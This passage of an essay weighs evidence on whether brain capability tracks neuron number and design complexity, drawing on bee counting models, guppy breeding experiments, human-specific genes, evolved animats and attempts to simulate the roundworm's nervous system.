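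Whether the hypothesis holds depends on which neurons are counted. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. They suggest that the elephant's senses and movements might explain the excess. This is reasonable, but the hypothesis then fits elephants only if cerebellar neurons contribute little to capability. Montgomery, Currie and colleagues, in *Ingredients for Understanding Brain and Behavioral Evolution*, object that the cortex and cerebellum gain neurons together in most mammals, so both may contribute. They add that the performance scores behind the hypothesis come from MacLean and colleagues' self-control tasks, which they consider a poor measure of general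 cognition. They think it is a mistake to look for a single best predictor, because different behaviours probably depend on different features of the brain.

The neurobiologists Dicke and Roth look for a general predictor of capability, and they get the best fit among mammals by combining the number of cortical neurons with how densely they are packed, how far apart they are and how fast their axons carry signals. On this account, two cortices with the same number of neurons can differ in capability because one is faster.

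Caspar and colleagues, who call neuron counts "noisy and still understudied" predictors, also point out that body mass alone accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals and about 90% among primates. It accounts for 60% among birds, and 88% among parrots and songbirds. Humans and ravens have roughly as many neurons as expected for their weight within their own group. Some of the extra neurons in a large species may therefore serve its larger body. Male southern elephant seals, for example, have brains 59% heavier than those of females, and their much larger bodies are a more likely explanation than higher intelligence.

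Body mass can't explain why a crow performs like an ape, because a crow is far smaller. It is therefore a weaker objection to comparisons between groups than to comparisons within them. Among primates, for example, species with more neurons usually also have bigger bodies, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

The critics have also withdrawn one of their own arguments. Caspar and colleagues once cited whales as having more cortical neurons than people without showing signs of greater intelligence, but a new count from a minke whale suggests that the older figures were far too high. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far to trust a correlation that weakens as the sample includes more distantly related animals. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, question the underlying picture of the cortex, the pallium and the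 octopus's vertical lobes as detached onboard computers that differ mainly in capacity.

### What small brains can do

If capability simply followed neuron number, animals with very few neurons should be able to do very little, and the roundworm roughly fits. It stops backing away when someone keeps tapping its dish, a simple form of learning called habituation. It learns to approach temperatures and salt levels at which it has fed and avoid those at which it has starved. It also learns to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. All this learning changes when the worm approaches or retreats, and no one has shown a worm learning an abstract rule.

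Bees fit this pattern much less well. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram and has fewer than a million neurons, according to Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*. Yet bees can learn to look for food after passing a certain number of landmarks, or to pick whichever of two cards has fewer shapes. Bees trained to pick the card with fewer shapes tend to prefer a blank card to one with shapes, which some researchers take as a sign that they understand zero. Bees can also learn to choose the image that matches one they have just seen, or the one that differs.

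These tasks may not need the abilities people assume they do. *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (Vasas and Chittka, 2018) reviews simpler explanations for success at several of them.

| What bees learn | Ability it seems to need | Cheaper explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the card with fewer shapes | Ideas of "less than" and zero | Fly over the shapes one by one and leave when a running total gets too high |
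| Choose the same image, or a different one | Ideas of sameness and difference | A small circuit with no higher-level control matches the bees' scores |
| Tell whether a shape is above or below a reference shape | A grasp of spatial relations | Look only at the bottom shape and check whether it is the reference |
| Skip a trial when unsure | Awareness of one's own knowledge | The circuit for ordinary associative learning may be enough |

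Vasas and Chittka worked out the first explanation in detail. A bee hovers only one or two centimetres from a card, so it sees a patch about the width of one shape. As it flies across, the light changes each time it enters or leaves a shape. One unit in their model detects these changes and signals them to two memory units, whose activity fades with time. The first memory unit gets a strong signal and jumps close to its maximum at every change. The second gets a weak signal and rises slowly, so its level reflects the number of changes. A fourth unit subtracts the second memory from the first.

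Suppose the first memory stays at 1 while the bee is scanning and each change adds 0.03 to the second. Each shape causes two changes, so the fourth unit is at 0.88 after two shapes, 0.82 after three and 0.76 after four. A bee that leaves whenever the value falls below 0.8, roughly the threshold Vasas and Chittka used, will accept a card with two shapes and reject one with four, without comparing the cards or representing a number as such. Given the recorded flight path of a real bee, the model predicted which cards the bee would land on and which it would leave. Like real bees, the model did better when the two numbers were further apart. It also chose zero over two, which the real bees had failed to do.

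The four-neuron figure leaves out much of what the bee needs. Many visual cells have already processed the model's input, and the model assumes the bee flies over each shape exactly once, so something else must steer the bee and remember where it has been. Vasas and Chittka had no recorded flight paths for the zero experiment, so they used idealised ones. They also expect a real circuit to need tens of neurons to cope with noise. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* adds that Vasas and Chittka tuned the connections by hand, which leaves open how a bee would learn them. Part of the skill lies in the flight pattern, and MaBouDi, Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, confirm that bumblebees inspect the shapes one after another.

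Experiments could also show that the model is wrong. It implies that bees would underestimate the number of shapes if something delayed them halfway, and that they can't learn to pick the middle of three numbers.

A circuit that processes the whole scene at once would still be small. *Counting insects* describes an older model with 530 units that can tell two items from three and can barely tell three from four, much like human infants. Another 500 neurons would add little to the size of even a fruit fly's brain.

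In *Are bigger brains better?*, Chittka and Niven (2009) argue that some brains are larger partly because large animals need larger neurons for physical reasons, and partly because larger brains contain more copies of the same circuits. Extra copies make the senses more precise, allow more parallel processing and add storage. Chittka and Niven doubt that they produce new kinds of behaviour, which they think may depend more on how the brain is divided into modules and how those modules are linked. A comparison of spiders supports their view. Scientific American's *The Genius of Pinheads* reports that a tarantula the size of a dinner plate does not behave in more complex ways than the Samoan moss spider, which is a third of a millimetre long.

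On this view, a brain could grow with hardly any addition to its plan. But the bee results concern one skill at a time, and capability also includes the range of things an animal can do. At 500 neurons per skill, a brain of a million neurons has room for 2,000 skills. The plan grows in proportion to the number of skills, as step 2 predicts, if each skill needs its own circuit with its own design, but not if one general circuit can learn many of them. Showing that each skill needs few neurons doesn't settle which is true.

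Researchers also apply a double standard, looking hard for simple explanations when a bee passes a test but less often when an ape does. Vasas and Chittka suggest that similar shortcuts may explain number sense in other animals that scan what they count. If so, some of the gap in intelligence that people see between insects and mammals comes from interpreting the same performance more generously in mammals.

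### Brain size and test scores in people

People are easier to compare on tests than animals are because they can all follow the same instructions. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, so psychologists combine scores from several tests into a single measure of general intelligence.

*Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* puts the correlation between this score and brain volume at about 0.24, after three decades of brain scanning. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, cite earlier studies that put it at about 0.3. Gideon Nave, Philipp Koellinger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 among 13,608 adults in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. They had only a short test of logic and reasoning, which Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news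 site, describes as noisy. Such noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. If we pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher score about 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance. The correlation may also vary between groups. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* found a significant correlation among women in every group examined, but not among men in two of the groups.

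Buchanan and colleagues used scans of 38,824 people to trace the white matter connections among 85 brain regions. People with more traced fibres tended to score higher, and the link appeared in 72 of the 85 regions, so no special module stood out. But the number of traced fibres correlates at 0.80 with brain volume. When the researchers corrected for the volume of each region, the average association per region fell from 0.10 to 0.03, so most of this result reflects brain size. A measure of how neatly the fibres line up, which hardly depends on brain size, still had a modest association with scores (median 0.13).

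But their method could not have detected a difference in architecture, because it divides every brain into the same 85 regions and keeps only the 818 connections consistently present in all three groups of participants. The analysis would therefore leave out a pathway that only a few people have.

In *Is There a Correlation Between the Number of Brain Cells and IQ?* (2020), Songthawornpong, Teasdale and colleagues examined whether people with higher IQ scores have more neurons. Their study predates Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, which supposes that nobody has checked. The researchers counted cells in the brains of 50 men whose IQ scores had been recorded while they were alive. IQ had no correlation with the number of cells in the cortex and only a weak one with brain weight. This counts against a strong link between cell count and IQ, but a sample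 of 50 is too small to rule out a weak one, because chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.28 in either direction, which is more than the usual correlation between IQ and brain volume.

The same kind of neuron may differ in structure and activity from person to person. In 2018, Natalia Goriounova and colleagues studied living tissue that surgeons had removed from the temporal lobes of a few dozen patients. Patients with higher IQ scores had neurons with longer, more branched dendrites, and these neurons kept producing fast electrical pulses even when firing repeatedly. The researchers' simulations suggested that larger dendrites help a neuron follow rapidly changing signals. But in the same year, Erhan Genç and colleagues estimated dendrites from brain scans of 259 healthy people and found that those with higher scores had sparser, less branched ones. The two methods measure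 different things in different people, so the results may not conflict, but neither is secure enough to rely on.

### Why differences within a species say little about new architecture

All healthy people's brains develop from nearly the same plan. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* reports evidence that the link between brain volume and intelligence is largely genetic and comes mainly from the total surface area of the cortex. Genes that make the cortex slightly larger do so without adding a new kind of part. A correlation among people can therefore show that some gains in intelligence need no new architecture, but not how far such gains extend, because human brains vary far less than those of different species.

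Herculano-Houzel observes that two people with the same number of neurons may differ greatly in ability because they have had different opportunities and practice. She concludes that differences between species are not simply a continuation of differences between individuals. For example, heavier brain structures contain more neurons when species are compared, but this does not hold among individual mice. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* found that the relationship held between groups of fish raised in different conditions but not within each group. Evidence from guppies bred for larger brains supports a link between neuron number and ability, but evidence from laboratory mice does not.

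Montgomery and colleagues accept that a correlation across species can be real without showing up within any of them. But they point out that every difference between species began as variation among individuals, which natural selection then acted on. That is a good reason to study individuals, though today's variation may not include the changes that mattered in the past. A useful new circuit may have spread to every member of a species long ago, so it would no longer distinguish one member from another.

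### One correlation, many possible designs

Comparative studies find that, within mammals or within birds, species with more neurons in the cortex or pallium tend to do better on some problems that call for flexible behaviour. How strongly this supports step 2 depends on what the extra neurons are.

Suppose a score rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in neurons. Each ten-point gain adds only three or four bits to the plan if the extra neurons form copies of existing circuits, but it makes the plan ten times as long if every new neuron needs its own entry. A graph of scores against neuron numbers would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, biologists would have to compare the kinds of neuron and the rules for connecting them in species with different scores. None of the work on self-control or innovation has included this comparison.

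The scores can't be used to estimate the exponent *k* either. No animal can score above 100% on the cylinder task, so it can't measure differences between species that have mastered it. A species with twice as many reported innovations is also not necessarily twice as capable.

Bird species that spend longer growing after they hatch tend to have more neurons in the pallium. Part of the increase in neurons may therefore come from the same developmental plan running for longer.

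## Experiments that breed, alter or simulate brains

Species with more neurons also tend to differ in body size, diet, senses and length of childhood, and any of these might explain their test scores. Experimenters can remove most of these differences by taking animals from one stock and changing their brains. They also know what they changed, so they can tell how much new design a gain in capability needed.

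### Guppies bred for larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for large and small brains relative to body size (*Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*). *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes the procedure. The researchers set up three separate populations of 75 pairs each. They let every pair breed, then killed the parents, weighed their brains and compared each weight with the usual weight for fish of that size. Offspring of the top quarter of pairs continued the large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom quarter the small-brained one. The lines differed in relative brain size by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males after two generations, and by 10.3% and 7.8% after three. The lines also differ in their numbers of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

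The first learning test used cards with two or four symbols. During training, food lay only beside the card with one of the two numbers. The researchers then removed the food and noted which card each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose the right number more often. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that these fish might have been hungrier or paid more attention to visual signs. The researchers replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that large-brained females were no readier than small-brained ones to eat an unfamiliar food, but they compared only 24 fish, too few to rule out a modest difference in appetite. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues gave a better answer in *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014). They offered males access to females instead of food, and large-brained males learned a maze faster.

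Larger brains did not always help. When researchers swapped the rewarded colour ten times in a row, so that a fish could do better by learning to expect a swap, brain size did not predict which fish adopted the better strategy. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that a larger brain helped females survive among predators but made no difference to males. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* that large-brained fish also had a more proactive personality, so they may have scored higher on some tests because they were bolder, not because they were better learners.

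Larger brains also had drawbacks. The large-brained fish developed smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, and the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello warned against extending the result beyond guppies, since large brains may have different drawbacks in other species.

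Despite these drawbacks, the larger brains required little design. In each generation, the breeders only chose about 19 of 75 pairs for each line, and recording such a choice takes less than 60 bits. The genetic variants that make brains larger were already present in the population, and there may not have been many of them. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* compared the genes active in the two kinds of line and found one, Angiopoietin-1, whose activity differed. Zebrafish grew smaller brains when the researchers partly blocked this gene. The comparison could have missed many variants with small effects, but the result suggests that a change in how strongly one existing gene acts can enlarge a brain by several per cent.

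### Enlarging one region

A second breeding programme targeted the telencephalon, a region at the front of a fish's brain that includes tissue many biologists regard as the counterpart of the mammalian cortex. In *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size* (2021), Fong, Rogell and colleagues selected guppies over four generations for the size of the telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain, with no apparent change in the other regions. In *Experimental expansion of relative telencephalon size improves the main executive function abilities* (2023), Triki, Fong and colleagues tested 48 males from the fifth generation. The telencephalon was 9.6% larger in one group than in the other, while total brain size was about the same.

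| Test | Ability tested | Larger telencephalon | Smaller telencephalon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn which colour marks food | Simple association | 79% of fish succeeded | 74% of fish succeeded |
| Relearn after the colours swap | Flexibility | 63% of fish succeeded | 48% of fish succeeded |
| Solve the cylinder task | Self-control | 37% of attempts correct | 32% of attempts correct |
| Find an object that has moved behind a screen | Working memory | 60% of choices correct | 49% of choices correct |

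The difference in the first row could easily be chance, but the other three were statistically significant. The fish with the smaller telencephalon were probably guessing on the last test, where chance is 50%. This pattern is more informative than a general improvement, because hunger or boldness should have helped with simple learning as well.

The effects were modest and did not appear on every measure. Triki and colleagues found no significant difference in the colour-swapping test when they counted correct choices instead of the fish that passed. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* reports that the two groups of females in an earlier generation did not differ in telencephalon size or performance, although individuals with a larger telencephalon did better. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports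 that shoals from the large-telencephalon lines decide faster when a predator threatens, but *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports no effect on how shoals move in open water.

All these experiments compare fish bred for large brains with fish bred for small ones. Part of each gap may therefore come from damage to the small-brained fish rather than improvement in the large-brained ones. Only a comparison with unselected fish could separate the two effects.

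The guppies show that, within one species, roughly a tenth more of the same tissue can improve performance with hardly any change in design, but this rule extends poorly across species. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* reports that ordinary guppies did about as well on the cylinder task as most of the mammals and birds in MacLean and colleagues' large comparison. Monkeys and apes were among the few animals that clearly beat them.

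### Human genes in other animals

Geneticists can make a more exact change by adding a single gene. ARHGAP11B exists in modern humans and their extinct relatives but in no other living species. It began roughly five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. Later, a change to one DNA letter altered how cells read the copy, which gave its protein a new ending.

In 2015, Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues switched this gene on in mouse embryos. The cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied, and in some embryos the cortex, normally smooth in mice, began to fold. Nereo Kalebic and colleagues put the gene into ferrets, which developed extra neurons in the upper layers of the cortex. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues did the same in marmosets, and at 101 days the fetuses had a larger and more folded cortex than normal. The researchers ended the pregnancies at that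 stage for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how such a monkey would behave.

The gene's effect on behaviour has been tested only in mice. In 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues reported that mice bred to carry the gene still had an enlarged cortex as adults and had more flexible memories. The mice were also less anxious, which complicates the result as the guppies' boldness did, because a calmer mouse may explore a test more thoroughly.

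The edit that created ARHGAP11B can be described in about 130 bits, less information than a few sentences of text contain. The description must include where the copied stretch starts and ends, where the copy goes, and which letter changed to what. Each position in a genome of 3 billion letters takes about 32 bits to name. The edit can be so short because the genome already contains a programme for growing a cortex. The new protein lets one kind of cell divide more times before that programme moves to its next stage, and the existing rules then place and connect the extra neurons.

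NOTCH2NL, a group of genes also found only in humans, has a similar effect. Two teams described it in 2018, using cells in a dish and organoids, small lumps of tissue grown from stem cells that develop somewhat like an embryo's brain. The genes delay dividing cells from turning into neurons, which leaves more cells to make neurons later. When Ian Fiddes and colleagues deleted the genes from human cells, the organoids matured sooner and stayed smaller. Organoids have no behaviour to test, but people sometimes inherit extra or missing copies of the stretch of DNA around these genes. People with missing copies often have small heads, and those with extra copies often have large ones. Extra copies are also associated with autism and delayed development, but not with unusual intelligence. Other genes lie in the same stretch, so NOTCH2NL may not be responsible, but these cases suggest that a larger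 brain is not necessarily a more capable one.

A gene can also improve performance by changing connections instead of adding neurons. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues gave mice another human-specific gene, SRGAP2C. Neurons in the upper layers of the cortex received more connections from other parts of the cortex, and the mice became better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

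These experiments are strong evidence that the size of a cortex and the length of the genetic instructions for building it can grow at very different rates. They are weaker evidence about capability, because the mice improved only slightly, and only on a few tests. They are also weak evidence about how hard such changes are to design, since the geneticists copied an edit that evolution had already found. It is unknown how many failed edits came before it.

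### Agents that evolve in a maze

Simulated evolution lets researchers record every ancestor and measure every connection. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes simple agents that evolved to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. An agent's brain has 12 on-off units: six sensors, four hidden units for memory and processing, and two units that control movement. A genome specifies the logic gates that connect them, and the agents do not learn during their lives. In each doorway, a signal shows whether the next door lies to the right. The signal vanishes once the agent moves on, so an efficient agent has to remember one bit.

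Edlund and colleagues started each of 64 runs with 300 random genomes and evolved them for 50,000 generations. They measured an agent's fitness as its progress relative to a perfect route. The best agent reached 88%. A controller written by hand reached only 93%, because the researchers forced all agents to act slightly at random. The best agent used only one of its four hidden units. Across the 64 runs, six measures of complexity correlated with fitness, with coefficients from about 0.34 to 0.94.

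Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 histories of 60,000 generations each, and changed the maze every 100 generations so that agents could not adapt to one layout. The strongest of the earlier correlations fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and within single histories it varied widely around an average of 0.69. Joshi and colleagues therefore asked instead how little complexity an agent can have at each level of fitness. They used four measures of complexity, all in bits.

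| Measure | What it captures | Highest possible | Hand-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory-motor mutual information | How much the sensors reveal about the next movement | 2 | 1.08 |
| Predictive information | How much the whole network's state reveals about its next state | 12 | 2.98 |
| Integrated information | Extra uncertainty about the previous state if one looks at the parts separately, after cutting the network at its weakest link | 12 | 1.68 |
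| Stochastic interaction | The same, after cutting the network into single units | 12 | 5.06 |

A network of two units shows how the measures differ. If each unit copies its own previous state, the network's state determines its next state, so predictive information is 2 bits. Integrated information is zero because each unit's present state can be predicted from its own past alone. If each unit copies the other instead, predictive information is still 2 bits, but integrated information rises to 2 bits because a unit's own past doesn't help predict its present state. For larger networks, researchers have to compare possible cuts to find the weakest link, and 12 units can be divided into groups in more than four million ways. They also search for the group of units with the highest integrated information, called the main complex, because a single disconnected unit would otherwise reduce the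 result to zero. Stochastic interaction doesn't require a search for the weakest link.

When Joshi and colleagues plotted complexity against fitness, the agents were spread throughout the area above a rising line, with none below it. The line was sharpest when complexity was measured as integrated information. Each level of fitness seemed to require a minimum complexity, which rose with fitness. Ashby's law predicts some such minimum, since an agent that reacts the same way to every wall can't find the doors.

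Fitness set no matching upper limit on complexity. Agents of equal fitness could differ greatly in complexity, up to the mathematical limits of the measures, because extra complexity carried no penalty in the simulation. The hand-designed agent was just above the minimum complexity for its fitness, but many evolved agents were far above it. If real brains are similar, anatomists find more complexity in them than their abilities require. Extra tissue in a real brain uses energy, though, so the excess is probably smaller than in the simulation.

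Two control experiments removed selection. In one, parents were always chosen at random, and the agents never became fit or complex. In the other, 64 populations evolved normally for 45,000 generations, and the fittest agent reached 91%. The researchers then chose parents at random, and within 1,000 generations the highest fitness was 0.03%. The highest integrated information fell from 1.57 bits to 0.12. This shows that selection for crossing mazes had maintained the complexity, although nobody had selected for complexity itself. It doesn't show that the fit agents needed all of it, because mutations that wreck a network destroy both useful and useless connections.

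### Harder tasks and better senses

If complexity aids capability, brains that evolve on harder tasks should be more complex. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, tested this with agents that catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each agent's brain had eight units: two sensors, four hidden units and two for movement. The sensors have a one-unit gap between them, so only a block at least three units wide can activate both at once. To recognise other widths, or to tell which way a block is drifting, the agent has to remember earlier signals. For each task, the researchers ran evolution 50 times, with 60,000 generations per run. They used a later version of the integrated information measure, so the values can't be compared directly with those from the maze experiment.

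| Widths to catch | Widths to avoid | Average final score | Best score with no integration | Correlation of integration with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 100% | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 96% | 0.27 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 90% | 0.50 |

The task in the last row needs the longest memory, and it produced the most integrated networks. All eight runs that scored above 90% on it had some integration. In the easiest task, 7 of the 13 agents that performed perfectly had none. In those seven, signals passed in one direction from sensors to movement, apart from hidden units that fed back on themselves.

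However, the results depend on the measure. In the two easier tasks, sensory-motor mutual information rose at first, then fell as the agents came to rely more on memory. An agent that acts from memory relies less on what it currently senses, so this measure can fall as behaviour improves.

Integration also depended on the agent's body. When Albantakis and colleagues disabled one of the two sensors in the easiest task, the average score dropped from 94% to 83%, yet the networks became more integrated, reaching about the same level as in the hardest task. The agents needed more complex brains because they had to use memory to make up for the missing sensor.

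*How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis, 2020) reports the reverse effect in a different task, where groups of agents had to move between two rooms without colliding. Agents with sensors on three sides performed better than those that sensed only what was in front, and coped better with most changes to their surroundings. Most of the agents with three-sided sensors had no integrated information. Fischer and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that more general intelligence always needs a more complex cognitive architecture.

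They also varied the number of hidden units. Agents with four did better than agents with two, but agents with eight did no better than agents with four. The larger brain could in principle have done everything the smaller one did. Fischer and colleagues suspect that it allowed more possible designs, which made the good ones harder to find through evolution. This result fits step 3 better than most of the simulation results do, though the extra difficulty came from size and brought no gain in capability.

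Integrated networks do have one advantage when their task changes. *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015) added blocks of new widths to a block-catching task that agents had already mastered. When the new blocks followed the old rule, the integrated agents lost less of their score, recovered faster and were still ahead after 30,000 generations. The advantage may come from the variety of integrated solutions. Among agents with perfect scores in the easiest of the earlier tasks, the integrated ones showed 332 different patterns of behaviour and the others only 44, so a mutation can more easily turn one integrated solution into another. Evolution may therefore arrive at integrated brains partly because so many are possible.

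### What the rising minimum shows

The agents had a fixed number of units, which is the strongest reason for caution about the minimum. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a network with no integration could in principle solve any of these tasks, given enough units and time. A small network has to use the same units for several purposes, which makes it integrated. The minimum therefore reflects how demanding a task is for a brain of limited size. An animal that can grow more neurons, or an engineer who can add more units, is not bound by it in the same way.

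Integrated information measures how strongly a network's parts depend on one another while it runs, not the network's description length, so a network with a very short plan can score very high. Giulio Tononi, one of the researchers on the maze and block studies, developed it as part of a theory of consciousness. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a regular arrangement of simple logic gates, which does nothing anyone would call intelligent, can have arbitrarily high integrated information if it is large enough. Predictive information and sensory-motor mutual information don't depend on Tononi's theory, and they also had a rising minimum in the maze, but they too describe a network's activity rather than the length of its plan.

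Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, came closer to testing complexity as a cause. They evolved agents to do one of two tasks, catching blocks or producing digits that look random, and rewarded them for both performance and one of eight properties of their brains or genomes. Each experiment had 128 runs. Five of the eight added rewards led to better block-catchers. Rewarding sparse connections improved block-catching but worsened digit generation, while rewarding dense connections did the opposite. Rewarding predictive information hurt performance in both tasks.

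Genome length, which could vary from 2,000 to 20,000 bytes, was one of the most helpful properties. It is only a rough stand-in for description length, since much of a long genome may do nothing, but the result still goes against the assumption that a longer description is harder to find. Spare length gives mutations room to copy a working gate and alter the copy, as happened with ARHGAP11B. Rewarding these properties helped the search for a good design, but when Schossau and colleagues rewarded them without also rewarding performance, the agents hardly improved at producing random-looking digits.

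Joshi and colleagues did not fit a curve to determine whether the minimum rises in proportion to capability or faster, and the answer would depend on the units. Each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely states that a network can distinguish, so a minimum that rose linearly in bits would rise exponentially in states. Fitness also can't exceed 100%, so any curve would stop short of minds more capable than those with perfect fitness.

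In simulated evolution, we can measure one kind of design difficulty directly by counting the generations a gain took. In the easiest block-catching task, the average score reached about 82% within 5,000 generations but took another 55,000 to reach 94%. This slowdown looks much less severe if we count mistakes instead, which fell by two-thirds, from 18% to 6%, over those 55,000 generations.

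## Attempts to reverse-engineer brains

Researchers who evolve agents in a computer can inspect every connection and replay every moment of an agent's life. Biologists have to recover this information from living animals, and have found that very hard even in the roundworm. Some people conclude from this difficulty that a capable mind must be extremely hard to build.

### The complexity brake as an argument

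Paul Allen and Mark Greaves put forward the complexity brake in 2011 in MIT Technology Review. They were answering Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into premises, which come down to four:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. People can get that software only by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch.
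3. All three routes need a scientific understanding of thought that people do not yet have.
4. This understanding gets harder to extend the deeper researchers look, so it will not arrive by 2045.

Premise 4 is the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves, quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, explain it by arguing that evolution shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors, so a closer look at the brain reveals more and more variation. Kurzweil's reply about the size of the genome rules this out for individual connections, but not for larger circuits.

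*Existential risk from AI* includes excerpts in which Allen and Greaves also wrote that major conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive when people predict them. That is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's date, but also a reason to distrust confident claims that the breakthroughs are far away.

Mapping the brain's connections seems to be getting easier. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping all the connections in a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, from January 2026, forecasts that new methods will produce the map in about five years for $100 million. Both figures are forecasts, but if the brake applied to mapping, the estimates should have risen.

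A map of a brain doesn't by itself explain how the brain works, however. Allen and Greaves, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, compare the problem to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy isn't enough, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

Premise 3 links understanding a mind to building one. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) includes Allen and Greaves's claim that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", along with Kurzweil's answer. Kurzweil partly agreed. He denied wanting to simulate a brain without understanding it, and said people would need to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Cannon rejected the premise, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems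 they do not understand. The roundworm is a direct test of Cannon's claim, because biologists have had its wiring map since 1986.

### From the worm's wiring map to a working worm

According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a successful simulation of a worm on a plate should behave as a real worm would, including when poked or exposed to a flash of light, and should keep doing so without its errors building up.

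Scientists have been trying to simulate the worm C. elegans for decades. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdős modelled its crawling in 1991. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control its movement, and the simulated worm reacted to virtual pokes on the head but did little else. OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011. That year David Dalrymple, who was working on a parallel project at MIT, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012, and the problem remains unsolved.

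The wiring map shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how strongly or quickly each synapse acts, or how much input a neuron needs before it responds. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) quotes a warning from Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder that without this information, nobody can work out from the wiring how even two neurons will behave.

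These values are hard to measure. The electron microscopes that produce the maps work only on slices of dead tissue. For decades the only way to measure a living neuron's electrical properties was to place an electrode on it by hand, and an experimenter can measure about three neurons at once.

The Hiroshima team got around this by having a computer search for values that made the worm react correctly to a poke. But many sets of values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose neuron A sends a signal to B, which passes it on to C, and each connection multiplies the signal by its strength. C receives six times the original signal whether the strengths are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. But if another neuron sends a signal into B, C receives three times that signal in the first circuit and six times in the second. A model that fits one behaviour can therefore fail to reproduce another.

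Neurons also release chemicals that change how other neurons respond, and a wiring map doesn't show when this happens. SoylentNews describes a 2026 study in which Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and colleagues followed worms as they turned towards or away from a smell. The researchers traced the manoeuvre through ten neurons that together detect the smell, plan the turn, reverse the worm and carry out the turn. While the worm reverses, the neuron RIM releases tyramine, which changes the activity of other neurons in the sequence. Removing RIM's tyramine largely disrupted both the sequence and the steering.

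Direct measurements confirm that signals do not simply follow the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time with light and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The wiring predicted the responses poorly, partly because some neurons affect each other chemically without sharing a synapse. But two studies from 2025, described in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, found that the wiring can still help to predict neural activity, although the map of connections looks little like the map of measured signals.

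Researchers can now explain some of the worm's individual behaviours, but they still have no model of the whole worm that meets Asterisk's standard. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, argue that the existing datasets are too small. The data on wiring, gene activity and signals are also hard to combine because they come from different worms. Haspel and colleagues propose to measure how every neuron affects every other, about 90,000 pairs, with equipment that could test some 50,000 worms a year. They conclude of OpenWorm, "Data was the limiting factor all along."

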